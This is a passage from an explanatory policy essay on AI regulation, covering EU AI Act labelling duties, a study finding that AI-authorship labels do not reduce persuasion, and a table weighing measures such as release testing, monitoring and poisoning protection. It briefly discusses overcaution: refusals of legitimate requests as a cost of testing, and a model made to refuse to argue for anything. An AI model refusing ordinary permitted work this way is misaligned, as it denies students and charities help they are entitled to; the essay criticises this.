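Under Article 50 of the AI Act, most of which has applied since August 2026, developers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. Those who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Since 2019, California has forbidden undisclosed bots that are meant to pass as human in order to sell something or influence a vote.

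Labeling an argument as AI-generated does little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and told them that an AI or a human expert had written it, or gave no author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. Labels on flattering replies were similarly ineffective.

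This is a weakness only if the aim is to protect people from arguments. If an argument is sound, people have no reason to discount it because a machine wrote it. Labels should matter more when the deception is about who is speaking. If 30 accounts attacking the bridge tax all carried a label, they would no longer look like 30 angry neighbours. But whoever runs such accounts has good reason to omit the label, and readers may then trust unlabelled accounts more.

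Compliance is hard to check, especially for text, because rewording can remove a hidden mark and detection software sometimes flags human writing as AI-generated. So many web pages now contain some AI text that labels could become too common to notice, and the same label would apply whether AI had corrected a spelling or invented a statistic. A strict duty to label would burden people who use AI to write in a second language, and checking which accounts belong to humans could end anonymity for people with good reasons to want it. Exempting text that a person has reviewed avoids some of these problems, but a propagandist could easily claim to have reviewed the text.

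### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Target | Who can check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a recommender | The user's choice | Regulators, and outsiders if the code and weights are public | Detail helps people exploit the feed |
| Feed without profiling | The user's choice | Any user | Less relevant posts |
| Platform risk assessment | The objective, if the platform decides to change it | Paid auditors and the Commission | Possible pressure on lawful speech |
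| Tests of a model before release | The output | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Delay, and refusals of legitimate requests |
| Monitoring after release | The output | Mostly the developer | Privacy of conversations |
| Protection against poisoning | The data | Regulators with access to the data | Loss of text from forums and small sites |
| AI labels | The user's choice | Almost anyone for a chatbot, hardly anyone for text | Burdens on honest users and loss of anonymity |

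The table leaves out data access for researchers because that access mainly helps outsiders check the other measures for platforms. This may make it the most valuable duty, even though it doesn't change a feed by itself.

The measures that are easiest to check are not necessarily the ones that protect people most. Any user can confirm that a platform offers a feed without profiling, but switching to it may not change their views. The experiments that moved hostile posts down suggest that changing the ranking objective could do more, but none of these rules directly requires it.

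How much a safeguard limits a chatbot's legitimate uses depends largely on what the safeguard tries to prevent. A developer could make a model less persuasive by having it refuse to argue for anything, but then it couldn't help a student prepare for a debate or a charity write an appeal. Telling a model to use only accurate arguments was more selective, because it weakened the case for conspiracy theories but not the case against them.
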